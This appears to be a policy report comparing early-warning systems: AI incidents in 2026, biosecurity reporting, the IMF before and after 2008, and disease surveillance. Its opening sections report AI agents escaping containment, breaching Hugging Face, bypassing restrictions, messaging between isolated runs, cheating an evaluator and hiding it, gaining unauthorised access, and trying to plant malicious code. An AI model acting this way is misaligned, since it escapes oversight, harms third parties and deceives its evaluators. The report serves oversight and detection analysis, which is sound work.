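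European law has a similar gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models, but it exempts research and testing done before a model is on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. He contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that this model accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

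A second case shows the European rules working, up to a point. OpenAI agents had occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and left roughly 18,000 posts, mostly messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the episode on September 5 and has since filed an incident report with the European Commission, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission would not disclose when the report arrived. A voluntary code that OpenAI has signed allows five days for reporting cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, but the wiki episode caused no measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any deadline applied. This is a poor design for early warning, because regulators can learn the same things about a model from harmless misbehavior as from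 misbehavior that does damage, and learn them sooner.

### Who investigated

OpenAI chose the first investigators itself. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what the agents had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks, and worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on the agents' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026, July updates). Three people from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to a summary of their report that beSpacific (2026) reproduced. They took no payment and said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted in the report.

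The only independent report covers about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 to 13, and focuses on how the agents reasoned and cooperated. It excludes the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. It also excludes the weeks from late May to early July, when OpenAI had signals and did not act on them, so an agency would learn little from it about why the warning failed.

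Government inquiries came later. On July 23 the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*) and the FBI declined to comment (Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). By early August a congressional subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records. By November the inquiries included those of a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. These bodies can compel testimony and documents that METR could not, but all of them are American, and their inquiries began after OpenAI had disclosed the incident.

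Several international bodies spoke about AI risk that summer, some more directly about the breach than others. The OECD's automated incident monitor logged the breach on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed it, but the entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and a notice that entries do not represent the OECD's official views. The FSB chair's letter of August 31 dealt with the cyber risk to finance. In mid-September the UN secretary-general warned about AI risk in general, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down*. The UN's scientific panel, whose regular task is an annual report on AI, then devoted its first thematic brief to the breach. The brief appeared 62 days after OpenAI's disclosure, close to the 56 days the FSB took in the case of Mythos.

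### What the UN panel found

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the panel's co-chair, named three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In his view, all three came together that summer.

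The panel distinguished its findings about the incident from its assessment of future risks. It found that agents had bypassed restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The immediate lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but the panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It also examined how the same mechanisms could cause worse harm in more capable agents, but did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing. It added that this uncertainty is not evidence of safety, and that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop stronger ones.

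OpenAI shut the agents down, so the incident is evidence that people could still regain control in July 2026. It is weak evidence about later models, because the shutdown depended on monitoring that had already missed or misjudged several signs, and a more capable agent might leave fewer signs.

In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the page that introduces the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes the most relevant finding for sector agencies. It observes that a failure at one company can spread to other companies and countries, and that no firm or government sees enough cases alone to spot every trend. This is the argument for pooling evidence that the earlier example of four agencies illustrated with numbers. The panel reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle such problems but made no recommendations. It collected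 no evidence of its own and relied on published research, METR's investigation and disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face. Its assessment therefore has the same narrow scope as METR's, and without the companies' disclosures it would have had nothing to assess.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to the whole approach. They argue that the system behaved as one would expect from its design, since OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few limits. In their view, calling the result a loss of control presents a company's negligence as a technical mystery, and saying that agents "willingly" took risks makes this worse by wrongly implying that they have minds. Nguyen and colleagues agree, and see no evidence that anyone would have been unable to control the agents.

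If the critics are right, the risk belongs to the ordinary regulators and courts that deal with careless companies. The critics have a good case about blame, although the panel itself attributed the agents' conduct to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Their remedy does less for detection, because a court can act only once someone knows of an injury and who caused it, and in this case the victim could not identify the cause until OpenAI did. The threat of liability might push developers to monitor their agents better, but it also gives them a reason to keep quiet about incidents that no outsider has noticed. Investigators of negligence and investigators of misalignment both need to know what the agents did, what staff saw and when.

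### Help with biological weapons

A general-purpose model might help a person with little training to obtain, make or spread a dangerous pathogen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices do this. The difficulty here is that several bodies each cover part of the subject.

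The WHO works on outbreaks and laboratory safety. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons. Its Implementation Support Unit, which has a handful of staff in Geneva, organises meetings and collects the yearly declarations that governments make to build trust. The convention has no inspectorate, but a government that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council. Interpol links the police forces of 196 countries through a national office in each, and Europol supports police forces in the European Union.

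A developer's staff might spot a user who seems to be planning an attack, or find in testing that a new model gives dangerously good instructions.

| Body | Could it receive a report about a suspicious user? | Could it receive a dangerous test result? |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | In principle, as an unofficial report, which it would have to check with the government concerned | By voluntary arrangement, with no set procedure |
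| Implementation Support Unit | Not as a case to pursue, since it cannot investigate | Not as a case to pursue; it could at most inform governments |
| Interpol | Normally through national police | No, since there is no suspect |
| Europol | Yes, since EU law has let it take personal data directly from companies since 2022 | No, for the same reason |
| National AI institutes | Outside their main work | Yes, under voluntary agreements |

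Reporting suspicious users through the police works reasonably well. An American developer worried about a customer in another country can tell the FBI, which can reach that country's police through Interpol. The WHO's remit is also a little broader than its critics might expect, because its International Health Regulations count any "occurrence that creates a potential for disease" as an event. Buying a pathogen would plausibly qualify, but a helpful answer from a chatbot is much harder to fit within that definition.

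The test result is the earlier of the two signals, and no international body is responsible for receiving it. It involves no outbreak, no suspect and no government in breach of a treaty. The WHO is the best placed of these bodies to understand it, since its laboratory specialists could judge whether the instructions would work. They could also warn the suppliers and laboratories most at risk. The WHO would have to keep the details secret, because a precise account of what a model can do would help would-be attackers. Developers would probably send these details only to a body with a proven record of keeping secrets, which is one reason they have preferred national institutes.

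### Where the signals are

The companies hold most of the evidence for both kinds of risk, and some of it goes unread. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and the earliest dated from April.

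Rates this low make monitoring difficult even for the company that holds the logs. For example, an automatic monitor that caught every bad run and wrongly flagged only one ordinary run in a thousand would raise 6 true alarms and about 141 false ones over Anthropic's 141,006 runs. Staff would have to dismiss about 23 false alarms for each real one. Küsters makes the same objection to relying on software that reads the agents' written reasoning. That reasoning can be clear in hindsight and still be of little use as an alarm across millions of runs.

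Outside evaluators have a smaller, better sorted collection of incidents. In May 2026, the month of OpenAI's first sighting, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had supplied their most capable internal models and much unpublished information. According to The Decoder, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anyone at an international agency who had read the report would have recognized the Hugging Face breach two months later as a known type of incident.

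National institutes produce signals too. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 17 unsanctioned actions by agents in its own cyber tests, 15 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the project's volunteer maintainer rejected it. IST judged this the fullest and most rigorous disclosure of the summer, which may be partly because the institute, as a government body, had no product to protect.

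### What evaluators may see and publish

Access improved considerably after the breach. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had access much like employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

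METR's November study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, is a fair test of how useful this access is. METR estimated from internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, a correction no outsider could have made from public information. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but a reader at the UN still has to take METR's word for the conclusion. Anthropic chose bank examiners as its model, but they report to a public authority that can act on information it cannot publish, and METR has no such authority behind it.

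No international sector agency has comparable access. The FSB had at most a briefing that its chair requested, and the UN panel worked from other people's reports. The closest equivalent is the European Commission's AI Office, a regional regulator. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), since August 2026 the office has been able to demand information and access to models for evaluation, and in serious cases to ask a developer to withdraw a model. It prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. Earlier in the year, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe). At the end of July it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and the Commission had opened a whistleblower tool (Fortune, 2026).

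The AI Office's legal power is strongest over models on the European market. The evaluators have access only when developers agree to it, but that access can include models that are never released. In the Hugging Face case, European officials could have asked to examine GPT-5.6 Sol, but they might well have had no right to see the internal model that did most of the damage. METR read that model's transcripts only because OpenAI agreed to provide them.

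## Why did the IMF miss the 2008 crisis, and did the repairs work?

Bank supervisors can order a bank to hand over its records, a power that no international body has over AI developers. Finance also has an agency, the IMF, whose duties include warning countries of trouble. Even so, from 2004 to 2007 the IMF reassured its members while the worst financial crisis since the 1930s was developing. Governments then spent years reforming the financial system, and the IMF's own evaluators documented both the failure and the repairs.

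### How a small loss spreads

Financial contagion is the spread of losses from one institution or country to others. Borrowing makes it worse. Suppose a bank funds assets worth 100 with 96 of debt and 4 of its own capital, and its lenders expect it to keep capital at 4% of assets. A loss of 1 leaves it with assets of 99 and capital of 3, so it has to sell 24 of assets, shrinking to 75, to get back to 4%. Sales on that scale push prices down and pass losses to other banks, which must sell in turn, much as in the IMF's account of a cyberattack.

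American house prices peaked in 2006. By mid-2007, defaults on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) had brought down hedge funds and mortgage lenders, and banks were becoming reluctant to lend to one another. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, investors also pulled money out of emerging economies that many economists had expected to escape the crisis. According to Wagner (2010), a background paper for the evaluation described below, even the usually stable lending that finances trade almost disappeared overnight.

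### What the IMF watched

The IMF's surveillance covered both individual countries and the world economy. A staff team visited each country, talked to officials and wrote a report for the executive board, which represents the member governments. The IMF also published the *World Economic Outlook* on growth and the *Global Financial Stability Report* on markets, each twice a year, and the board held confidential briefings on global risks. In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank added the Financial Sector Assessment Program, in which specialists examine a country's financial system in depth. They use stress tests, which estimate what banks would lose in a bad scenario. Countries could refuse an assessment, and the United States did so repeatedly between 2004 and 2007.

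The IMF's best early-warning tool, the Vulnerability Exercise, did not cover rich countries. The IMF had launched it in 2001, after crises in Asia and elsewhere, to rate the weaknesses of emerging economies. Using data from September 2007, the exercise rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme as moderately or highly vulnerable. Some senior staff and board members had wanted to include advanced economies as early as 2003. Other staff later explained that telling those governments they were on the list would have been uncomfortable.

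When the IMF finally extended the exercise in 2009, staff ran the new method on data that had been available in 2006. The method put the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland at high risk of a crisis in 2007. Its designers already knew what had happened, so this is weak evidence that they would have seen the crisis coming, but it does suggest that ordinary statistics contained some warning of it.

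### Few clear warnings

In Lamdany and Wagner's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), a team from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works separately from management, studied the IMF's surveillance of 40 economies, concentrating on 2004 to 2007. The evaluators asked whether the IMF had identified the weaknesses that made a crisis possible and had told its members about them. They thought it unfair to test whether the IMF had predicted the crisis itself. They read internal and published documents, interviewed officials, board members and staff, and set aside any individual opinion that no other evidence supported. They acknowledged that they were judging with hindsight.

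They found few clear warnings. In April 2007, with American subprime lenders already failing, the *World Economic Outlook* said that global risks had declined since September 2006. The IMF had praised the light regulation of American finance and pressed Germany and Canada to become more innovative and profitable. Some of the rules it wanted them to loosen helped protect them during the crisis. Iceland's banks had grown from about 100% of national income in 2003 to almost 1,000%, yet in its 2007 review the IMF called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable" and worried mainly about overheating.

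Lamdany and Wagner attributed the failure to several connected causes. The most important was groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group not to question its shared assumptions. Most of the staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline large banks and that a major crisis in an advanced economy was unlikely. They were also somewhat in awe of the American and British central banks, which had more data and many well-qualified economists. They saw a sharp fall in the dollar as the main danger and tended to overlook evidence of other risks, but the dollar rose when the crisis came.

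The IMF's units also kept information to themselves. In a survey, almost half of the respondents from departments that review countries said they seldom or never used the IMF's own financial stability report. One unit covered both Ireland and the United Kingdom, but it raised concerns about an overheated property market only with Ireland. In August 2008, weeks before Iceland's banks collapsed, the IMF issued an alarming review of the country's economy and another review that found its financial system resilient.

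Reluctance to criticise powerful members also contributed to the failure. Staff reported no overt American pressure to change their findings, though some other large countries did push for softer ones. Much of the restraint was self-censorship. One employee said that "you're owned by these governments", and several senior staff thought that strong dissent could ruin a career. Biagio Bossone, who contributed to the evaluation, argued in VoxEU that American economic thinking had shaped the IMF so thoroughly that it was least prepared to see a crisis in the United States, the country at the centre of the system.

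### What the staff answered

The staff accepted the verdict and most of the recommendations but disputed parts of the diagnosis in a reply that the IMF Independent Evaluation Office published with the study. They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". They said colleagues had considered the dissenting views but misjudged them against a much larger body of mainstream evidence. They also pointed out that the few people who had foreseen trouble were macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, so hiring a wider range of people might not have helped.

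The two sides disagreed most about data. Lamdany and Wagner thought missing data was not a core cause, because staff had ignored or misread much of the data they had, and because the IMF was able to estimate in April 2008, without any new access to data, that losses might reach $1 trillion. The staff replied that they had lacked data on the links between large institutions, and that supervisors had resisted sharing it. Without that data, nobody at the IMF could tell whether banks had really passed on the risk of their mortgages or moved it somewhere less visible.

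The evaluators are right that the IMF's lack of data should have discouraged it from praising arrangements it could not examine. But by April 2008 the markets for mortgage securities had collapsed, and falling prices had revealed losses that were still hidden in 2006. Measuring the danger before the collapse would have required the supervisors' figures.

The staff also objected to the advice that the IMF should err more often on the side of emphasising risks. They feared that IMF officials would protect themselves by listing every conceivable danger, and that governments would stop listening. Officials from some member countries already complained to the evaluators that IMF reviews contained a "laundry list" of warnings without priorities or probabilities.

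### Where the warnings stopped

People inside and outside the IMF saw parts of the danger. Raghuram Rajan, its chief economist, gave the clearest warning at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2005. He argued that pay in finance rewarded risk-taking and that financial innovation could leave countries more exposed to turmoil. If confidence failed, he said, banks might stop lending to one another and a full-blown crisis could follow. He thought this was unlikely but would be very costly.

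The IMF put Rajan's speech on its website, and he repeated the argument elsewhere, but it changed neither the IMF's work programme nor the reports that followed. Most staff who discussed it with the evaluators said that colleagues had thought the danger unlikely, and some said that other departments resented him taking the lead on financial questions. Nobody at the IMF was responsible for following up a warning from its chief economist.

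Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own and use as a meeting place, had begun warning earlier. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe in 2002, and Borio and William White in 2003, urged central banks to consider rapid growth in credit and asset prices when setting interest rates. Governments knew of this work. White was among the people officials named most often when telling the evaluators who had warned them. But officials had typically disregarded the few who gave warnings, because years of calm growth seemed to prove them wrong. IMF reports rarely mentioned outside analysts who had written about the mounting risks, which the evaluators attributed more to an insular culture than to ignorance.

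| Warning | Who gave it | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| An "epidemic" of mortgage fraud, 2004 | The FBI | Not part of the IMF's message on housing |
| Credit and asset prices rising too fast, 2002–03 | BIS economists | Central banks and governments that heard it and disagreed |
| "Calm before the storm", spring 2005 | A member of the IMF's board | The board, whose doubts did not change the headline message |
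| Interbank lending could freeze, August 2005 | Rajan | The IMF, where nobody had to follow it up |
| Outline of a systemic crisis, 2006 | IMF financial experts, in a background paper | A file, since no one pursued it |

In the detection terms used here, the IMF had the signals and a few of its people recognised the risk. Detection failed at the next two steps, because departments did not combine their findings and the IMF's public message drew attention away from the doubts printed further inside the same reports. The FBI's concern about fraud on mortgage applications was a signal from a different remit. The fraud was a police matter, but it also meant that the loans inside many supposedly safe securities were worse than their paperwork suggested.

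### An insurer with many supervisors

Several authorities each examined part of American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers. Its life and property insurance businesses were mostly sound, but a small unit based in Connecticut and London, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, contracts that pay the buyer if a loan or bond fails. At the end of 2007, the unit's swaps covered more than $500 billion of assets, including about $78 billion of complex securities backed largely by mortgages.

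The contracts required AIG to hand over cash as collateral if those securities lost value or its own credit rating fell, even before any default. AIG also lent out bonds that its life insurers owned and invested much of the cash it received in mortgage securities, but it had to repay that cash when the borrowers asked for it. When mortgage securities fell in value, both businesses needed large amounts of cash at the same time.

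| Authority | What it could see | What it missed or could not reach |
|---|---|---|
| State insurance regulators | The insurance companies, including the lending of their bonds | The swaps, which were outside the insurers |
| Office of Thrift Supervision, a US regulator of savings banks | The parent company and, by law, the whole group | How much cash the swaps could demand |
| French and British regulators | AIG's bank in Paris and parts of its London business | The rest of the group |
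| US derivatives regulator | Very little, since Congress had exempted most such swaps in 2000 | The swaps themselves |
| Federal Reserve | Banks that had bought AIG's protection | AIG, which it did not supervise |

On paper, the Office of Thrift Supervision was responsible for overseeing the whole AIG group because AIG owned a savings bank. But the bank was a tiny part of AIG's business, and the office's expertise was in home loans. Its acting head told the Senate in 2009 that it had not foreseen how far the swaps could damage the group. AIG's trading partners understood the danger sooner because they constantly revalued the securities, and Goldman Sachs began demanding collateral in the summer of 2007. On September 16, 2008, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion to keep it from collapsing.

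The purchases looked prudent from the buyers' side, because a supervisor who inspected a European bank would have found that it had insured its loans with a highly rated company. Only someone who added up all the buyers' contracts could have seen that they depended on the same seller. Shared dependence on one AI model is hidden in the same way.

Since 2008 the United States and many other countries have required dealers to report swaps to central databases, so officials can now add them up. The US also created a council of regulators that could place a company like AIG under Federal Reserve supervision. The council did so with AIG in 2013 and ended the supervision in 2017.

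### The repairs

At the London summit in April 2009, the G20 governments turned the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 countries had founded ten years earlier after the Asian crisis, into the FSB. The FSB has a wider membership, including all the G20 countries, and a mandate to look for vulnerabilities across the financial system. IMF staff had found in their analysis of the 2008 crisis that surveillance was fragmented and no one had a view of the whole, and the FSB was meant to fix this.

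The G20 also asked the two bodies to run an Early Warning Exercise together, and they tried it out in spring 2009. Twice a year, they look for tail risks, unlikely events that would do great harm. According to the IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023), the IMF leads on economic risks and government debt and the FSB on regulation. Robinson (2014) explains in *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis* that an IMF team gathers candidate risks from markets, academics and colleagues. The IMF's second-in-command approves a final selection and presents it to finance ministers and central bank governors at the IMF's spring and annual meetings. The chair of an FSB committee gives a separate presentation.

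The organisers made the meeting secret so that ministers would speak frankly. Attendance is limited to two people per seat on the ministers' committee, although about 80 people are still in the room. Only the lead speakers receive papers in advance, and no one takes formal minutes. Ministers were keen to attend, and many valued hearing their colleagues' views more than the warnings.

Secrecy limited the exercise's effect. Many senior officials told Robinson that their own minister had passed on little of what was said, and very few of his interviewees could name a policy that the exercise had influenced. One central bank governor had asked his staff to follow up a risk, and one finance minister had used an idea from the meeting in a speech. Governments had created the exercise to connect the IMF's and the FSB's knowledge, but within five years the two bodies were giving separate presentations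 at the same meeting. In 2012 they stopped agreeing on a joint list of key risks, partly because it took so much work. Robinson judged their presentations consistent but not integrated, and warned that the exercise could miss dangers that arise when financial rules and the wider economy interact.

The other repairs addressed particular gaps:

- From 2011, spillover reports examined how policies in China, the euro area, Japan, Britain and the United States affect other countries.
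- In September 2010 the IMF's board made financial-stability assessments compulsory every five years for the 25 largest financial sectors, a number it later raised to 29. The United States, which had declined for years, now had to take part.
- A group of junior staff, none of them involved in the IMF's other risk work, met to suggest dangers that their seniors might have overlooked.

By 2014 the IMF had nine risk exercises led by five departments, and few people could absorb all the results. Staff also remained cautious about speaking up. Junior and mid-level professionals do most of the analysis, so they are the most likely to notice something new, but in a 2013 survey fewer than one in five of them agreed that employees could challenge the usual way of doing things. Among senior managers the figure was 58%.

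With five years between assessments, a new weakness in the financial system goes unassessed for two and a half years on average. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concluded in 2014 that the five-year interval was too long to detect emerging vulnerabilities in time, and it proposed annual updates for the five to seven largest financial centres. According to the Office's *The Chairman's Summing Up*, most board members saw limited merit in this, partly because of the cost. The board was also divided over whether to share the findings of the Early Warning Exercise more widely.

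### What happened in the next shocks

The new system's first trials were not encouraging. In 2014, officials told the evaluators that the IMF's warnings about the euro area's debt crisis and the market turbulence of 2013 had been neither timely nor clear. The turbulence began when the Federal Reserve signalled that it would slow its bond purchases and investors withdrew money from emerging economies. In 2011 the IMF had seen little evidence that such purchases were behind the flow of money into those economies, so it had less reason to expect an outflow when the purchases slowed.

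In *IMF Financial Surveillance* (2019), Lamdany, Takagi and colleagues judged the IMF's financial work substantially better than before 2008 but uneven, and cautioned that no major crisis had yet tested it. They thought the five-yearly assessments were still too infrequent to catch fast-developing risks. They proposed keeping the assessments compulsory for only the five most important centres, so that specialists could spend more time on countries that looked vulnerable. The pandemic reached financial markets fourteen months after the IMF's board discussed their report.

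Officials had practised for an epidemic before March 2020. The World Bank had helped to organise four simulated outbreaks in a year, the fourth at its annual meeting in Washington (Virginia Gazette, 2017). In 2018 the IMF called for steps to manage the economic risk of epidemics. The FSB had recommended in 2017 that regulators deal with investment funds that promise investors their money back within a day while holding assets that take longer to sell.

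People discussed these two facts separately, and nobody seems to have warned publicly that an epidemic could set off a run on such funds. On February 20, 2020, the IMF's head named the outbreak as a threat to the recovery, but the IMF kept its forecast of 3.3% global growth for the year, according to The Japan Times (2020). Within a month, investors were selling even US government bonds to raise cash, and the Federal Reserve had to buy huge amounts of bonds to steady the market. The world economy shrank by about 3% that year.

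Many British pension schemes had used borrowed money to hold more government bonds, and had to supply cash if bond prices fell. The Bank of England examined this risk in 2018 and concluded that the schemes could cope with a rise of one percentage point in interest rates. In late September 2022, after the government announced large unfunded tax cuts, long-term rates rose by more than that within days. Schemes sold bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further, until the Bank bought about £19 billion of bonds.

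Supervision was divided here too. The Pensions Regulator supervised the schemes, the Financial Conduct Authority supervised the firms that managed their money, and authorities in Ireland and Luxembourg supervised many of the funds involved. The Bank of England had still looked across these boundaries four years earlier and found the right weakness, but it had underestimated how fast prices could move.

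*American regional banks, 2023.* Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. When it failed on March 10, 2023, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open criticisms of the bank. Four days earlier, the head of the US deposit insurer had said publicly that American banks had about $620 billion of such losses. Supervisors had the data and had recognised much of the problem, but they had not forced the bank to fix it before depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. The IMF's last compulsory assessment of the United States dated from 2020, before rates began to rise, and the next was not due until 2025.

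| Shock | What officials knew beforehand | Who knew it | What they missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | An epidemic was likely at some point; some funds could suffer runs | World Bank and IMF; FSB | That one could trigger the other |
| Pension funds, 2022 | Schemes would need cash if bond prices fell | Bank of England | The size and speed of the fall |
| Regional banks, 2023 | Banks had large unrealised losses; one bank was badly run | US supervisors | How fast depositors could leave |

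Officials had identified an important part of the danger each time, which is an improvement on 2007. But the most useful knowledge about the British and American cases came from national authorities with legal access to firms, while the international bodies gave more general warnings. The Early Warning Exercise may have done better than it appears, but the IMF keeps its presentations confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether ministers heard about any of these risks in advance or calculate how often the exercise is right.

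The gap that March 2020 exposed remains. In April 2026 the IMF (2026) was still calling for better data on financial firms other than banks. That August, the Financial Stability Board's chair warned G20 ministers about private credit, much of which these firms provide.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

The failure inside the IMF resembles the one inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach, when one team's evidence did not reach the leaders who needed it. More information will not help an organisation if nobody has the job of connecting it, so an agency that began to collect AI incidents would need a named person who had to answer each serious warning, including one from a junior employee. Rajan's speech suggests that warnings from senior staff need the same rule.

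The political obstacle also applies to AI. Before the 2008 crisis, the United States had the financial system that most needed inspection, but the government could refuse it. The country now has most of the leading AI developers, and no treaty obliges it to let an international body examine them. The government accepted compulsory financial assessments only after the crisis, which is a discouraging precedent for inspecting AI laboratories before a crisis happens.

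The interval between checks matters more for AI than for banks because a developer may replace a model within months. A five-year cycle is slow for checking a bank's balance sheet and almost useless for checking an AI model.

Other parts of the financial system are harder to copy. Supervisors can compel banks to report their loans, capital and trading positions in a standard format, and they have decades of practice in interpreting the reports. Even so, Robinson found that the IMF's access to the data supervisors collect on the largest banks through the FSB was highly restricted for legal and confidentiality reasons. Lamdany and colleagues thought that a stress test of the global system would depend on better access. If a government institute obtained an AI developer's test results, it would probably need a separate agreement to share them with the WHO or the IMF.

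Finance also has a record of past crises to learn from. The IMF's model for emerging economies uses 28 variables, such as public debt and the current account balance. For each variable, staff find the threshold that would have given the lowest sum of two rates, the share of past crises missed and the share of quiet periods with false alarms. Variables that performed better get more weight. One that missed 30% of crises and raised false alarms in 40% of quiet periods scores 100 − 70 = 30, while one with 20% of each scores 60 and gets twice the weight. No one can set thresholds for loss of control of AI in this way, because there has been no catastrophe to calibrate them on. The record of AI incidents is growing, but most are near misses, and an agency that set its thresholds from them would be guessing about whether they would warn of a catastrophe.

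The reason for keeping the Early Warning Exercise secret applies only partly to AI. If the IMF announced that a country's banks were weak, depositors might rush to withdraw their money and cause the collapse it feared. A warning that a chatbot gives bad medical advice does not cause the harm it describes. An AI warning body could therefore publish far more than the IMF does, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and outsiders could check its record.

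Late detection may also be less harmful in finance than in AI. In 2020, 2022 and 2023, warnings failed to prevent financial panics, but central banks contained them within days or weeks by supplying cash. AI has no equivalent of a central bank. A developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers, but it cannot retrieve the copies if it has released the model for anyone to download.

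## What have disease alert systems caught and missed?

Nobody can take back a virus once it has crossed borders, so health officials depend on finding outbreaks early. Governments have accepted an unusual duty to reply within 24 hours when the WHO asks about a possible emergency it has heard of from a newspaper or an email list. The SARS, Ebola and COVID-19 outbreaks show how much detection has improved and where it still fails.

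### From a list of diseases to four questions

The duty comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. Governments adopted the first version in 1951, and by the 1990s it applied only to cholera, plague and yellow fever, as Baker and Fidler explain in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* (2006). The WHO could use only what governments told it, and governments often didn't report outbreaks because they feared losing trade and tourists. When a new pneumonia, later named severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), appeared in southern China in November 2002, the regulations did not require China to report it.

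The WHO had been revising the rules since 1995, and SARS hurried its members into agreement. The regulations of 2005, in force since 2007, introduced event-based reporting, a duty to report any event that meets general criteria of danger, whether or not its cause is on a list. A short list survives in Annex 2, since a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza always requires a report. For another group that includes cholera and Ebola, and for any other event that might concern foreign countries, officials must answer four questions:

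1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer is yes to two of the questions, the government must notify the WHO. National officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 hours to send the notification. The rules tell local staff to report immediately, but the 48 hours start only when the report reaches national officials, so a week's delay in a provincial office breaks neither deadline.

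The southern Chinese pneumonia would have met this test by early 2003. Its cause was unknown, which made it unusual, and health workers were catching it, which the annex lists as a sign of serious impact. Officials could have answered both questions without identifying the virus. The fourth question is odder because officials must predict how other governments will behave. The annex lists requests for more information from foreign officials or international media as one reason to answer yes, so a rumour abroad can push a government towards reporting.

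British researchers tried a draft of the questions on the 30 events published in the surveillance bulletin for England and Wales in 2003. Twelve would have required a report, including every event the researchers considered a potential emergency. That is encouraging, but a good national system had already noticed all 30, so the trial could not show how the questions work where doctors have no laboratory.

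Baker and Fidler expected most notified events to turn out not to be emergencies. The system can tolerate this because a notification is not a public warning. The WHO generally may not pass a notification on to other governments until it has confirmed international spread, found that control is likely to fail or declared a public health emergency of international concern. Only the WHO's director-general can make that declaration, after consulting the country and a committee of experts. A mistaken notification takes up a few hours of some officials' time, so notifying the WHO requires far less evidence than raising a public alarm. The same is true of the request for data that the WHO could have made about chatbots.

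### What the WHO may do with a rumour

The WHO was collecting rumours of outbreaks before its rules gave it the right to use them. WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) describes the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, a Canadian program that the WHO had used since 1997. The software searched more than 950 news feeds and discussion groups for key words and picked up over 18,000 items a day, of which about 200 deserved a closer look. It supplied the first hint of about 40% of the 200 to 250 outbreaks that the WHO verified each year. At that rate, analysts examined about 73,000 items a year to get first word of 80 to 100 outbreaks. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* gives an earlier count, which credits the network with 56% of 578 outbreaks between 1998 and 2001, even though the network searched mostly English-language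 sources.

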